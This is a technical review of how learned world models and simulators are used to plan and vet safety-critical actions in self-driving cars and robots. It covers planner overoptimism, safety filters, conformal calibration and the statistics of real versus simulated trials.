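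More search could not make up for the missing data. In a simulated block-pushing task, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 lowered regret from 0.45 to 0.30 at the 5% level, but at the 0.5% level regret went from 0.75 to 0.77.

A model's predictions can also be too optimistic in situations its training data doesn't cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows a model that, in an unfamiliar situation, predicted that the robot would jump from the edge of failure to a safe state. Such errors are a particular concern for emergency manoeuvres. Hard swerves are rare in driving logs, so the model's predictions may be least accurate for the action a car most needs to evaluate.

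### Road users who react wrongly or not at all

Many driving simulators replay recorded traffic. In the setup *DriveMLP* (2026) describes, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the simulated car does. This can make an action look more dangerous or safer than it is. If the car merges in front of a vehicle that kept its speed in the recording, the replay may show a crash that a real driver would have braked to avoid. If the recorded driver slowed to let the car in, the replayed vehicle slows even when the simulated car forces its way in. *ReactDrive* (2026) makes the same point with a car that shifts to the right, which is safe or unsafe depending on how others respond.

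Simulated drivers that react can still react unrealistically. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) compared simulated vehicles with recorded ones in 288 scenarios. Vehicles in World Engine, a leading earlier simulator, started to react at about the right time but about twice as hard, with a median peak acceleration or braking of 4.7 m/s², compared with 2.3 m/s² for the recorded vehicles. Their collision rate was 10.4%, compared with 3.5% in the recorded data.

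A model that overestimates how hard other drivers will brake can make a narrow gap look safe. If a car merges 5 m/s more slowly than the vehicle behind, that vehicle closes in by 5² / (2 × 2.3) = 5.4 m while it brakes at 2.3 m/s², but by only 2.7 m at 4.7 m/s². If the planner assumes the stronger braking but the driver brakes at the weaker rate, it could accept a gap 2.7 m too short.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, point out that existing benchmarks often let the simulator control the car as well as the surrounding traffic, so they do not directly test how the traffic reacts to an unexpected action. Their benchmark supplies car behaviour that differs from the recorded log and checks whether the other road users avoid collisions, respect the map and move in physically possible ways.

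### Why the winning plan tends to be overrated

Even a model whose errors average out to zero will usually overrate the plan that a planner picks. Suppose n plans are equally good, and each predicted score contains an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the highest score, which is the one with the luckiest error. On average, that error is

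∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below x.

| Number of plans | Average error of the winning score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Similar plans share some of their errors, so choosing among 1,000 variants of one manoeuvre produces less overrating than choosing among 1,000 independent plans. But overrating can still let an unsafe plan pass a safety limit. Suppose a car compares 100 manoeuvres that each carry a 10% crash risk, and its risk estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The manoeuvre that looks safest will have an estimated risk of about 10 − 2.51 × 3 = 2.5%, so it will usually pass a 5% limit that every manoeuvre should fail.

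Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, trace this effect to a 2006 paper on decision analysis by James Smith and Robert Winkler, who called it the optimizer's curse. (Lu and Fayyazi's team is not the one behind RISE.)

When plans differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. If true scores have a standard deviation of τ and errors one of σ, both normally distributed, the real part is on average

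τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose a search compares 100 plans, and the plans' true values and the model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1 (τ = σ = 1). The plan with the highest prediction appears to be 3.55 above the average plan, but its true value is only 1.77 above it. The best plan is 2.51 above. Searching still helps, but half of the predicted gain comes from model error. As a search narrows, the remaining plans become more alike, so τ shrinks. If the errors do not shrink too, the choice depends increasingly on them.

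### Evidence that planners exploit world models

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, observed this in released world models. In their main test, they used DINO-WM to guide an agent through a door between two rooms. The cross-entropy method tried 300 action sequences per round, and for 148 problems they executed its current plan after every round.

| Rounds of search | Plans that reached the goal |
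|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The plans' predicted costs fell as the search went on. Over 30 rounds, the search found a working plan for 122 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of them. Among the finalists in round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost, compared with only 44% by round 20.

Tian and colleagues found the cause in the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model therefore underestimated how far an action would move the agent, so the search chose actions that were too large. After retraining on corrected positions, 82% of the final plans succeeded.

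In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that the search had already solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, so exploitation of model errors is common but not inevitable.

Replanning can hide a model's errors in ranking actions. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) executed all 64 final candidates of a small search on a maze task. At least one candidate reached the goal in 130 of 144 episodes, but the top-scored candidate did so in only 81. With a much larger search, the top-scored candidate succeeded in 75.7% of episodes and a random finalist in 76.9%, so the final ranking added nothing. Yet the robot reached the goal in 91% of episodes when it replanned. A car that has only one chance to swerve cannot rely on replanning.

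A planner can exploit errors in a learned score as well as errors in a learned transition function. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studied planners whose scores were learned from human preferences. Searching harder lowered the true return on all but one task. When the score was perfectly accurate, searching harder maintained or improved the return on all but one task.

### Accurate predictions in the wrong order

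Suppose two hypothetical models predict the car's impact speed, in m/s, on the slippery road if it brakes at once or 0.2 s later:

| | Brake at once | Brake later | Mean squared error | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 8.8 | 9.8 | | brake at once |
| Model A | 10.8 | 11.8 | 4.00 | brake at once |
| Model B | 9.4 | 9.2 | 0.36 | brake later |

Model B leads to the wrong action even though its error is less than a tenth of model A's, because all of that error is in the predicted difference between the two actions. Model A's error is the same for both actions, so it doesn't change which one ranks higher.

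Min and colleagues separated the error common to all actions from the error in the differences between actions, using four types of world model on four simulated tasks. The common error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences between actions improved the ranking more than correcting only the common error, although it left more total error. A common error in the latent state can still affect the choice, because its effect on the squared distance to the goal varies between actions. In a separate experiment, correcting the common error worked better on two tasks.

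Further training can lower a model's prediction error without much improving its choice of plan. Lu and colleagues trained two models further, which lowered each one's prediction error on development data by 23%. They then measured the gap between the plans the models picked and the plans they would have picked with perfect predictions. Training closed 57% of this gap for the model used to push a block to a target, but only 8% for the model used to move a cube. For the cube model, training had mostly removed errors that did not change the ranking of the candidate plans.

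Realistic video does not reliably indicate a good choice of action either. Kim and colleagues ranked a model's decisions by PSNR, a standard measure of how closely a generated video matches the real one. The 22% of decisions with the highest PSNR had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. In a comparison of two models, the standard model produced more realistic videos than one developed with their method, but its regret was 3.1 times as high.

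### Measuring the choice itself

To measure ranking quality directly, researchers can execute every candidate from the same starting state. Zhang and Li divide the model's regret by that of a random choice:

normalised regret = (cost of chosen plan − lowest cost) / (average cost − lowest cost)

with the numerator and denominator each added up over all episodes. A score of 0 means that the model always picked the best candidate, and 1 means that it did no better than chance. On the maze task, the score was 0.39 for the candidates in the first round of search and 0.61 for those in the last, which were harder to tell apart.

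This test can also show whether a failure comes from the predictions or from the score used to judge them. When Zhang and Li replaced the predicted outcomes with encodings of the real ones, normalised regret in the last round fell from 0.61 to 0.06 on the maze, but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on a block-pushing task. Better predictions would hardly help on the block-pushing task, because the latent distance to the goal is a poor score there.

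A simpler measure is the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order. *MA-WAM* (2026), which tested a planner for several agents, reports 58% to 74% across five settings, where chance would give 50%. This measure counts a serious mistake the same as a trivial one, so regret is more informative for safety. The normalised error Q of Min and colleagues measures how far the predicted differences are from the true ones. In the braking example, the true difference is 1.0 m/s. Model A predicts it exactly, so its Q is 0. Model B predicts −0.2 m/s, so its Q is (−1.2 / 1.0)² = 1.44, which is worse than the Q of 1 it would get by predicting no difference.

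A planner needs calibrated scores if it has to keep a car's crash risk below a limit, but not if it only compares actions. With calibrated scores, about 5% of the plans with a predicted crash risk of 5% end in a crash when the car carries them out. Engineers have to check calibration on the plans the planner picks. In the example with 100 manoeuvres, the estimates are correct on average over all the manoeuvres, but the chosen ones crash four times as often as predicted.

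These measures are easiest to apply in a simulator, which can restore the starting state. On a physical machine, randomised trials can check only the average difference between two plans, not whether the model ranks them correctly in each trial.

### Physical-reasoning tests

Researchers also test whether video models obey physics. *MMGR* (2025) rates videos of physical interactions and sports, and *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) evaluates generated videos using detailed questions about their objects, actions and physics. WorldModelBench checks for five kinds of violation, such as objects passing through each other. Its scores below come from the *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026), by the developers of a competing model.

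| Test | Date of results | Sora 2 | Veo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMGR, overall physical score | December 2025 | 70% | 51% |
| Physics Question Scene Graph, physics | June 2026 | 0.69 out of 1 | 0.68 out of 1 |
| WorldModelBench, physics | June 2026 | 4.84 out of 5 | 4.80 out of 5 |

The same two models get almost full marks for physics on WorldModelBench but much lower marks on the other tests, so WorldModelBench's physics score no longer separates the leading models well. MMGR's results come from only about 50 videos per model.

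Physics-IQ compares a generated continuation with the real recording. It covers 396 scenes of solid mechanics, fluids, optics, heat and magnetism, according to *Cosmos 3* (2026). Supreeth and Mehta, in *CausalPhysics*, report scores of 24.1 for the original Sora, 31.8 for V-JEPA 2 and 46.8 for their own model. These figures cover older systems, and *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) has since revised the test to improve its prompts and remove measurement artefacts.

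All four tests rate videos one at a time. Although a low score suggests that a model may have a problem, a high score does not show that it would correctly predict how the outcome changes when a car brakes earlier. Testing that would require varying the action from the same starting state.

### When an ensemble shares the error

A common remedy is to train several models and penalize plans for which their predictions differ. Lu and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different random seeds, averaged the scores they gave each plan, and subtracted a penalty when those scores differed. On the block-pushing task, the success rate rose from 89.6% with one version to 92.0% with three. A single version that evaluated three times as many candidate plans succeeded 89.3% of the time, so the gain did not come from extra computation.

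The benefit is limited because the versions make similar mistakes. If their errors have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ, averaging M versions leaves an error variance of

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ) / M)

Lu and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.8 between the errors of different versions of the model on the block-pushing task. At that correlation, averaging the predictions of three versions would reduce the typical error by about 7%, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it by only 11%. Versions trained with different methods shared less of their error and tended to improve the choice of action more, though the difference was not statistically significant on any single task.

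Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reveal an error that every member shares. Suppose five models learn to predict braking distance from dry-road logs. On a slippery road, they all predict that the car will stop in 14.3 m. Because they agree, the planner applies no disagreement penalty, and the car hits an obstacle at 8.8 m/s. Confounded logs can also cause all the members to make the same error.

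Tian and colleagues tried an ensemble of five predictors on the task with the mislabelled positions. It raised success from 39% to 61%, well below the 82% reached with correct labels. If all five learned from the same wrong positions, their disagreement could not reveal that error.

### Penalties, shorter rollouts and training on failures

Penalizing uncertainty can improve the choice of action when a model overrates unfamiliar plans more than familiar ones. Suppose a familiar plan has a predicted lead of 2 over the average and an unfamiliar plan has a predicted lead of 3. If, on average, 80% of the familiar plan's lead is real but only 40% of the unfamiliar plan's is, the expected true leads are 1.6 and 1.2, so the planner should choose the familiar plan. If the percentages were equal, correcting for overrating would make the scores more accurate without changing the choice.

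The planner needs a way to identify unreliable predictions, but a model can be confident where it has no data. Kim and colleagues compared ways of collecting 300 new clips when the existing data barely covered the necessary actions. Collecting clips where the model was most uncertain reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.38, no better than collecting more of the usual data. Collecting them where the training data had gaps reduced it to 0.29. Penalizing unreliable predictions can also rule out an emergency swerve because the logs contain few examples.

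Tian and colleagues instead penalise plans whose actions don't match the predicted motion. A small network estimates the total action needed to get from one predicted state to the next, and a plan's score gets worse if it commands a different amount. This raised success on the mislabelled task from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model. But on two tasks where the planner rarely lost a solution, success fell from 67% to 52% and from 100% to 92%. The check would also fail to detect that a pedestrian was missing from the prediction, because the car's predicted motion could still match its commands.

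Shorter rollouts leave less time for errors to grow, but they can end before a collision that the planner needs to predict. Stopping the search early is a separate remedy with its own limits, since the search on the mislabelled task reached only 56% even at its best round. Frequent replanning corrects many errors, provided the first action leaves the machine time to recover.

Training on failures addresses the cause more directly, but only if the new data contain the missing information. Lu and colleagues added training data from plans that the planner had proposed and the simulator had executed, but detected no improvement in selection. Kim and colleagues' targeted clips helped because they showed actions the original data lacked. For a car, the missing cases include hard swerves on slippery roads and close encounters with pedestrians. Engineers can stage some of these on a test track with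 dummies, but they have to simulate many of the others, and the resulting data contain the simulator's errors about grip, contact and human reactions.

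## What simulated comparisons can support in a safety decision

A model that is wrong about grip, contact or human reactions can still be useful, depending on how engineers use its predictions. They can compare simulated actions to find dangerous cases for testing, rank actions that other evidence has shown to be acceptable, veto an action, or authorise one because the simulation predicts no harm.

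| Use | What the model has to get right | What an error can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finding test cases | some realistic dangers | a wasted test, or a danger that nobody tests |
| Ranking acceptable actions | the order of the actions | a worse choice among acceptable actions |
| Vetoing an action | most dangerous actions, and the safety of the fallback | a missed danger or a needless stop |
| Authorising an action | every serious danger and how likely it is | an accident that the simulation appeared to rule out |

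Suppose the model in the car example treats every road as dry. Engineers could still use it to discover that swerving is dangerous when a vehicle is hidden in the next lane. They could also use it to block a swerve whenever the sensors detect a vehicle there. But if they used it to authorise braking, they would allow a manoeuvre that ends in a crash 30% of the time.

### Finding dangerous cases

Recorded drives contain few crashes, so engineers look for ways to turn safe recordings into dangerous test cases. Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, start from a scene in which nothing went wrong and ask which other road user kept it safe, for example by waiting at a junction. They then generate a version in which that road user doesn't wait:

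1. The method scores every road user whose path crosses the car's or who shares its lane. For a crossing, the score is the relative speed divided by the difference in arrival times plus 0.5. At a relative speed of 10 m/s, a vehicle that arrives 2 s after the car scores 10 / 2.5 = 4, and one that arrives 0.5 s after it scores 10. The method picks one road user, giving priority to clear crossings.
2. A diffusion model generates the movements of everyone in the scene, starting from random noise and removing the noise in 100 steps.
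3. During these steps, the method pulls the chosen road user towards the crossing point and shrinks the difference in arrival times. It penalises jerky motion and leaves the other road users to react as the model predicts.

A test engineer can use any realistic driver who fails to wait, so the method does not need to reconstruct the hidden situation of the recorded drive. An accident investigator would need that reconstruction to work out what the recorded driver would have done.

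Jing and colleagues tested the method on 100 recorded scenes. For every scene, they generated 16 versions and kept the most dangerous, and they did the same for the competing methods. The table shows the results 8 to 10 seconds into the simulation.

| Method | Scenes with a collision | Average distance from the recorded paths |
|---|---|---|
| CounterScene | 22.7% | 1.88 m |
| STRIVE | 15.3% | 2.72 m |
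| CCDiff | 12.3% | 2.09 m |

The 22.7% measures how well the method finds collisions, not how often they happen. If the 16 versions of a scene were independent, a collision rate of 1.6% per version would produce at least one collision in about 23% of scenes. The distance from the recorded paths is also an imperfect measure of realism. It shows that the method changed the paths only slightly, but even a slight change can be something no driver would do.

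Choosing the right road user made the scenes more realistic but hardly more dangerous. With everything else unchanged, the method's choice gave collisions in 11.0% of cases and a distance of 0.72 m, averaged over two shorter horizons, while a random choice gave 10.0% and 1.02 m. Gradually closing the gap in arrival times had a larger effect on danger. When Jing and colleagues removed the part of the method that does this, the collision rate fell from 11.0% to 7.5%.

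The method also worked without retraining on 100 scenes from a second dataset, nuPlan. After three seconds, its collision rate was 5.4%, compared with 14.1% for CCDiff, with about as much hard braking as CCDiff. After seven seconds, both had a collision rate of 40.2%, but the method stayed closer to the recorded paths.

All of these experiments took place in simulation, which is less of a problem when searching for dangers than for the other uses. If a generated case looks important, engineers can check whether it is physically possible and stage it on a test track. If the case turns out to be unrealistic, they lose some time. The more serious limit is that a search can't find dangers the model can't represent, so a search that finds none is weak evidence of safety.

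Ma and colleagues warn that a future isn't credible just because a model can generate it. They want each alternative future to be based on current observations, calibrated uncertainty, relevant past events or a bounded change to the scene. They also note that a model trained on extra examples of rare events needs its probabilities recalibrated. Otherwise a planner could overestimate how often these events happen on the road.

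### Ranking actions that are already acceptable

Suppose a warehouse robot can carry a box along three routes, all of which meet the site's safety rules. If the model ranks a slower route first, the robot takes longer than it needs to, but an error that affects all three routes equally doesn't change which one it takes.

To find out whether a simulator ranks correctly, engineers can run the same control policies in the simulator and on real robots. An invented example shows why they should report the absolute errors as well as the correlation:

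| Policy | Success in real trials | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 35% |
| C | 40% | 20% |

The simulator ranks the policies correctly, with a correlation of 1, but its success rates are wrong by 25 percentage points on average. An engineer could use it to choose policy A, but not to decide whether A meets a requirement of 75% success. A simulator that underestimated failures would be more dangerous, and its correlation could still be 1, for example if it reported failure rates of 1%, 2% and 3% when the true rates were 10%, 20% and 30%.

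A small number of real trials can confirm only fairly large differences between policies. Engineers would need about 1,100 trials of each policy to reliably distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 75%, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If simulated results for two similar policies differ from the results of 20 real trials, the real results may therefore be the misleading ones.

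A model that ranks policies correctly can also still rank individual actions incorrectly. A policy's success rate is an average over many situations, so errors in individual situations can cancel out. A planner has to choose between braking and swerving in one situation, where other situations can't offset an error. For that choice, engineers need the regret tests described earlier.

### Vetoing an action

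A safety filter checks each action a planner or human operator proposes and replaces it with a fallback action if it looks dangerous. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter that works in the latent space of a world model, so it can prevent failures that are hard to describe with equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

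A world model was first trained on recordings that included failures. People then labelled the images in which a failure was visible, and a classifier learned to assign each latent state z a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure has already happened.

A margin for the present moment isn't enough, because a machine can be certain to fail before anything has visibly gone wrong. In the car example, stopping from 15 m/s on the slippery road takes 38 m. If the car can only brake, it is already certain to hit an obstacle 30 m ahead. The filter therefore learns a second quantity, the safety value:

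V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z') }

where z' is the latent state that the model predicts after action a. The maximum picks the safest available action, and the minimum keeps the worst moment along the way. V is therefore the smallest margin the machine will have from now on if it does its best to stay safe. If V is negative, the model predicts that the machine will fail whatever it does. The filter learns V by reinforcement learning on simulated rollouts, along with a fallback policy that picks the action with the highest V.

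The filter predicts the next latent state for a proposed action and calculates that state's value. If the value is above a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over. In a simulated task where a robot had to lift a block from between two others, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the outer blocks began to tip. The classifier detected a failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

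Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a robot arm that picked up an open bag of sweets. The training data consisted of 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of lifting the bag without a spill and 150 of spilling. A deliberately poor control policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 attempts, both with and without the filter.

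Fifteen attempts are enough to show that the filter helped, but too few to measure its failure rate precisely: 4 failures in 15 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 55%. The filter also failed to prevent spills with two bags of another brand, which were stiffer than the one in the training data. With one of them, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can prevent only outcomes that the world model can predict, and that it comes with no formal assurance.

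### Filters that detect unfamiliar states

A filter can also treat unfamiliar states as dangerous. UNISafe, the system in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much their predictions differ beyond what ordinary randomness would explain. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system counts the transition as a failure when learning the safety value, so the fallback policy learns to avoid unfamiliar states as well as known failures. If even the fallback action would lead somewhere unfamiliar, the robot stops and requests human help.

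The developers tested UNISafe on a robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a tower without making it collapse. They replayed 50 recorded sequences of actions that had brought the tower down. The tower still collapsed in 82% of the replays with an ordinary latent safety filter and in 8% with UNISafe. But these replays could not show how often UNISafe would have interrupted a sequence that was going well.

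Simulations of a similar task give a rough idea of that loss. Each row shows results for the same control policy, which learned from demonstrations to pull out the middle block of a stack.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

UNISafe prevented most failures, but more than a quarter of the attempts ended without a result. The ordinary filter did worse than no filter. Vetoing an action helps only if the replacement is safer, and this filter's fallback policy had learned from the same faulty predictions.

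UNISafe's developers set its threshold using familiar recordings that they had kept out of training. For the Jenga task, this gives a statistical guarantee that, in about 90% of new familiar runs, at least 90% of the steps will count as familiar. The guarantee limits false alarms, but not how often the system mistakes an unfamiliar state for a familiar one, which is the more dangerous error.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, produced this error in a simulation. They added a slippery zone that made a car travel 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The predictions of the networks in UNISafe still agreed, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with the sensor readings that follow. After large errors, it checks a wider range of latent states around the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value in that range.

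One experiment compared four filters, including UNISafe and a new one, in 480 runs on a robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Each filter received 20 recordings of failed throws and 20 of successful ones under each of three conditions. When someone jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures, while the other two mostly did not. When the model received delayed camera images, the best of the other filters rescued half as many throws as the new one.

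This filter can respond only after a prediction has turned out wrong. If a car drives onto ice, the first large error appears when the car is already sliding. The formal guarantee is also weak. With the settings used in the robot trials, it ensures that in at least 75% of runs, the prediction error will exceed the filter's allowance in at most 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. The guarantee covers prediction errors, not accidents, and it assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal note that the filter's interventions can break this assumption if the calibration data contain no recoveries.

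### How many dangerous actions get through

Engineers can use conformal calibration to limit the share of dangerous actions that a filter misses. They give each recorded dangerous action a danger score and use these scores to choose a threshold. The filter then blocks every action that scores at or above the threshold. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, did this with 598 dangerous actions held out of training and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score.

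If a new dangerous action comes from the same source as the 598, it is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined ranking. It gets through only if its score is below the threshold, which puts it in one of the lowest 11 places. The probability of that is at most 11/599, or about 1.8%. This limit holds regardless of the model's quality, but a poor model has to block more safe actions to meet it.

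The limit on missed dangerous actions applies to all of them taken together. Mootz and colleagues simulated a planner steering a ball through a maze with one randomly placed block. The filter missed 1.8% of all dangerous actions, as intended, but it missed 15.3% of those where the danger came from the block. The camera images showed the block, but the latent state did not retain it. They also tested the filter on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made an action dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter did not distinguish the two in any pair.

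A car's filter could fail in the same way. If 1% of dangerous situations involve pedestrians, a filter could miss all of those situations and still meet a 2% limit on misses. Engineers can reduce this risk by calibrating the filter separately for each important type of danger and testing it on pairs of scenes that differ only in whether a pedestrian is present.

In the maze, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels worked much better. The filter that used it missed 2.9% of the dangers caused by the block and blocked 16% of safe actions instead of 30%. The table shows what happened when a planner used each filter.

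| | No filter | Filter using the planner's latent state | Filter using a separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 72% | 39% | 72% |
| Stopped without reaching it | 0% | 61% | 22% |
| Hit a wall | 37% | 1% | 6% |
| Hit the block | 11% | 3% | 1% |

(The first two rows count only episodes in which the goal was reachable, and the last two count all episodes.)

Conformal calibration relies on new dangerous actions being similar to the recorded ones. The recorded actions in the maze were random, whereas a planner tends to pick actions whose danger the model underestimates. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the method to a planner's actions for future work. Stricter limits also require more recorded dangerous actions, at least 99 for a limit of 1% and at least 9,999 for a limit of one in 10,000.

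### Authorising an action

Passing a filter does not show that an action is safe. Suppose a machine follows conservative rules, and 20 of every 1,000 actions it proposes are dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of them lets two through. Now suppose engineers trust the filter enough to drop the rules, leaving it as the only safeguard. If the machine then proposes 400 dangerous actions per 1,000, the filter lets 40 through, even though it still catches 90%.

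Authorising an action based on a simulation requires the most evidence because the engineer is relying on the absence of a predicted harm. A predicted collision gives people something specific to check. When the simulation predicts no collision, the output looks the same whether the action is safe or the model left out a pedestrian, used the wrong value for grip or stopped the rollout too soon.

Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes prediction from safety assurance, which builds justified confidence that a system will operate acceptably safely in its intended context. This confidence depends on assumptions about factors such as visibility, sensors and road conditions. A model may have learned that poor visibility is associated with collisions, but before authorising a manoeuvre in fog, engineers also need to know how the fog changes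 the sensors' reliability and whether earlier tests still apply. Zou observes that world models often omit such assumptions and limits.

Real trials can supply part of the evidence, but they are an expensive way to show that something is rare. If an action fails with probability p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a record at 95% confidence is the one for which

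(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. With one failure in 300 trials, the limit rises to about 1.6%. To show that failures happen less than once in 100,000 attempts, engineers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, under conditions that match the machine's later use.

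A simulator can run 300,000 trials in far less time than physical testing would take, but the rule of three bounds only the failure rate inside the simulator. If children step out from behind parked vans in reality but never in the simulation, more simulated trials will not reveal the danger.

### Combining simulated and real trials

A small number of real trials can correct a large number of simulated ones if engineers also simulate each real trial. The method, known as prediction-powered inference, adds the average error in the paired trials to the simulated failure rate:

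estimated real rate = simulated rate + average of (real result − simulated result)

where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. Suppose a robot fails in 4% of 10,000 simulated trials. Engineers also run 200 real trials, in which it fails 18 times (9%), and simulations of the same 200 trials, in which it fails 9 times (4.5%). The estimate is 4% + 9% − 4.5% = 8.5%.

Whether the simulations make this estimate more precise depends on whether they fail in the same trials as the real robot:

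| | Standard error of the estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 200 real trials alone | 2.0 percentage points |
| With simulation, if all 9 simulated failures also happened in reality | 1.5 percentage points |
| With simulation, if none of them did | 2.6 percentage points |

In the better case, the simulations are as useful as about 170 extra real trials. In the worse case, the engineers would have done better to ignore them, even though the simulated failure rate is the same in both. To help, a simulator has to predict which trials will fail, not just the average failure rate.

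The correction assumes that the paired trials are a random sample of the conditions that the simulations cover. If all 200 took place on dry floors and some of the 10,000 simulations had wet ones, the correction would not account for the simulator's errors on wet floors. It is also of little use for very rare failures. If neither the robot nor the simulator fails in any of the 200 pairs, the average error is zero, but by the rule of three the simulator could still be missing failures that happen in up to about 1.5% of trials.

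The European Union's rules for approving automated driving systems, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require a manufacturer that relies on virtual tests to show that its simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce reference data, whether the data and algorithms are sound, whether the people using them have the necessary skills, and whether the tools suit their intended purpose. For a learned world model, the last requirement is likely to be the hardest to meet, because validating a model for following another car on a motorway doesn't show that it is credible for a child stepping into the road near a school.

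### Waiting, slowing down or looking again

If the evidence is too weak to justify any proposed action, a machine may be able to postpone the choice. Ma and colleagues list five possible responses: act, revise the action, gather more information, defer the manoeuvre or abandon it. A car preparing to turn left across traffic, with its view blocked by a parked lorry, could creep forward until it has a better view, or wait if that is safe.

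The argument for this is strongest when delay does little harm and a failure would be irreversible. Cao and Bansal make this point about their robot arm, which can still finish its task after an interruption but can't undo a failure. Slowing down early can also make the uncertain comparison unnecessary. If the car in the running example starts to brake 40 m before the obstacle, it stops in time on either surface, so the decision doesn't depend on the grip.

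Taking another sensor reading before acting can reduce crash risk even in an emergency. Suppose the car is 25 m from the obstacle, and a sensor can establish within 0.2 s whether the next lane is free. The lane is free with probability 90%, and the car then swerves safely, assuming it still has room. If the lane is occupied, the car brakes and crashes only if grip is low, which has a probability of 30%. The total crash risk is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, compared with 10% for swerving at once. But because the car brakes later, the remaining crashes happen at 9.8 m/s, compared with 8.8 m/s if it had braked at once.

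But the car has little time to keep looking. Even on a road with good grip, it needs 14.3 m to stop, so after about 0.7 s of further travel at 15 m/s it can no longer stop in time. If the planner keeps waiting for a clearer answer, it eventually loses the option of swerving too.

Waiting can also create danger over a longer period. Ma and colleagues point out that repeated caution in traffic can cause deadlock or make others behave less predictably. A stopped car may be safe in a car park but not on a railway crossing. A humanoid robot carrying a load can't freeze mid-step, because it has to regain its balance before it can wait.

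The fallback therefore needs its own evidence of safety. Mootz and colleagues' proof that it is safe to refuse an action applies only if the machine starts in a state from which the fallback can recover. In the maze, braking was the fallback, and the ball stopped without a later collision in all 2,500 rollouts they checked. For the car 25 m from the obstacle, braking fails in 30% of cases, so a planner that vetoed swerving and braked by default would triple the risk of failure. The planner should score waiting, slowing and stopping in the same hidden situations as the other actions.
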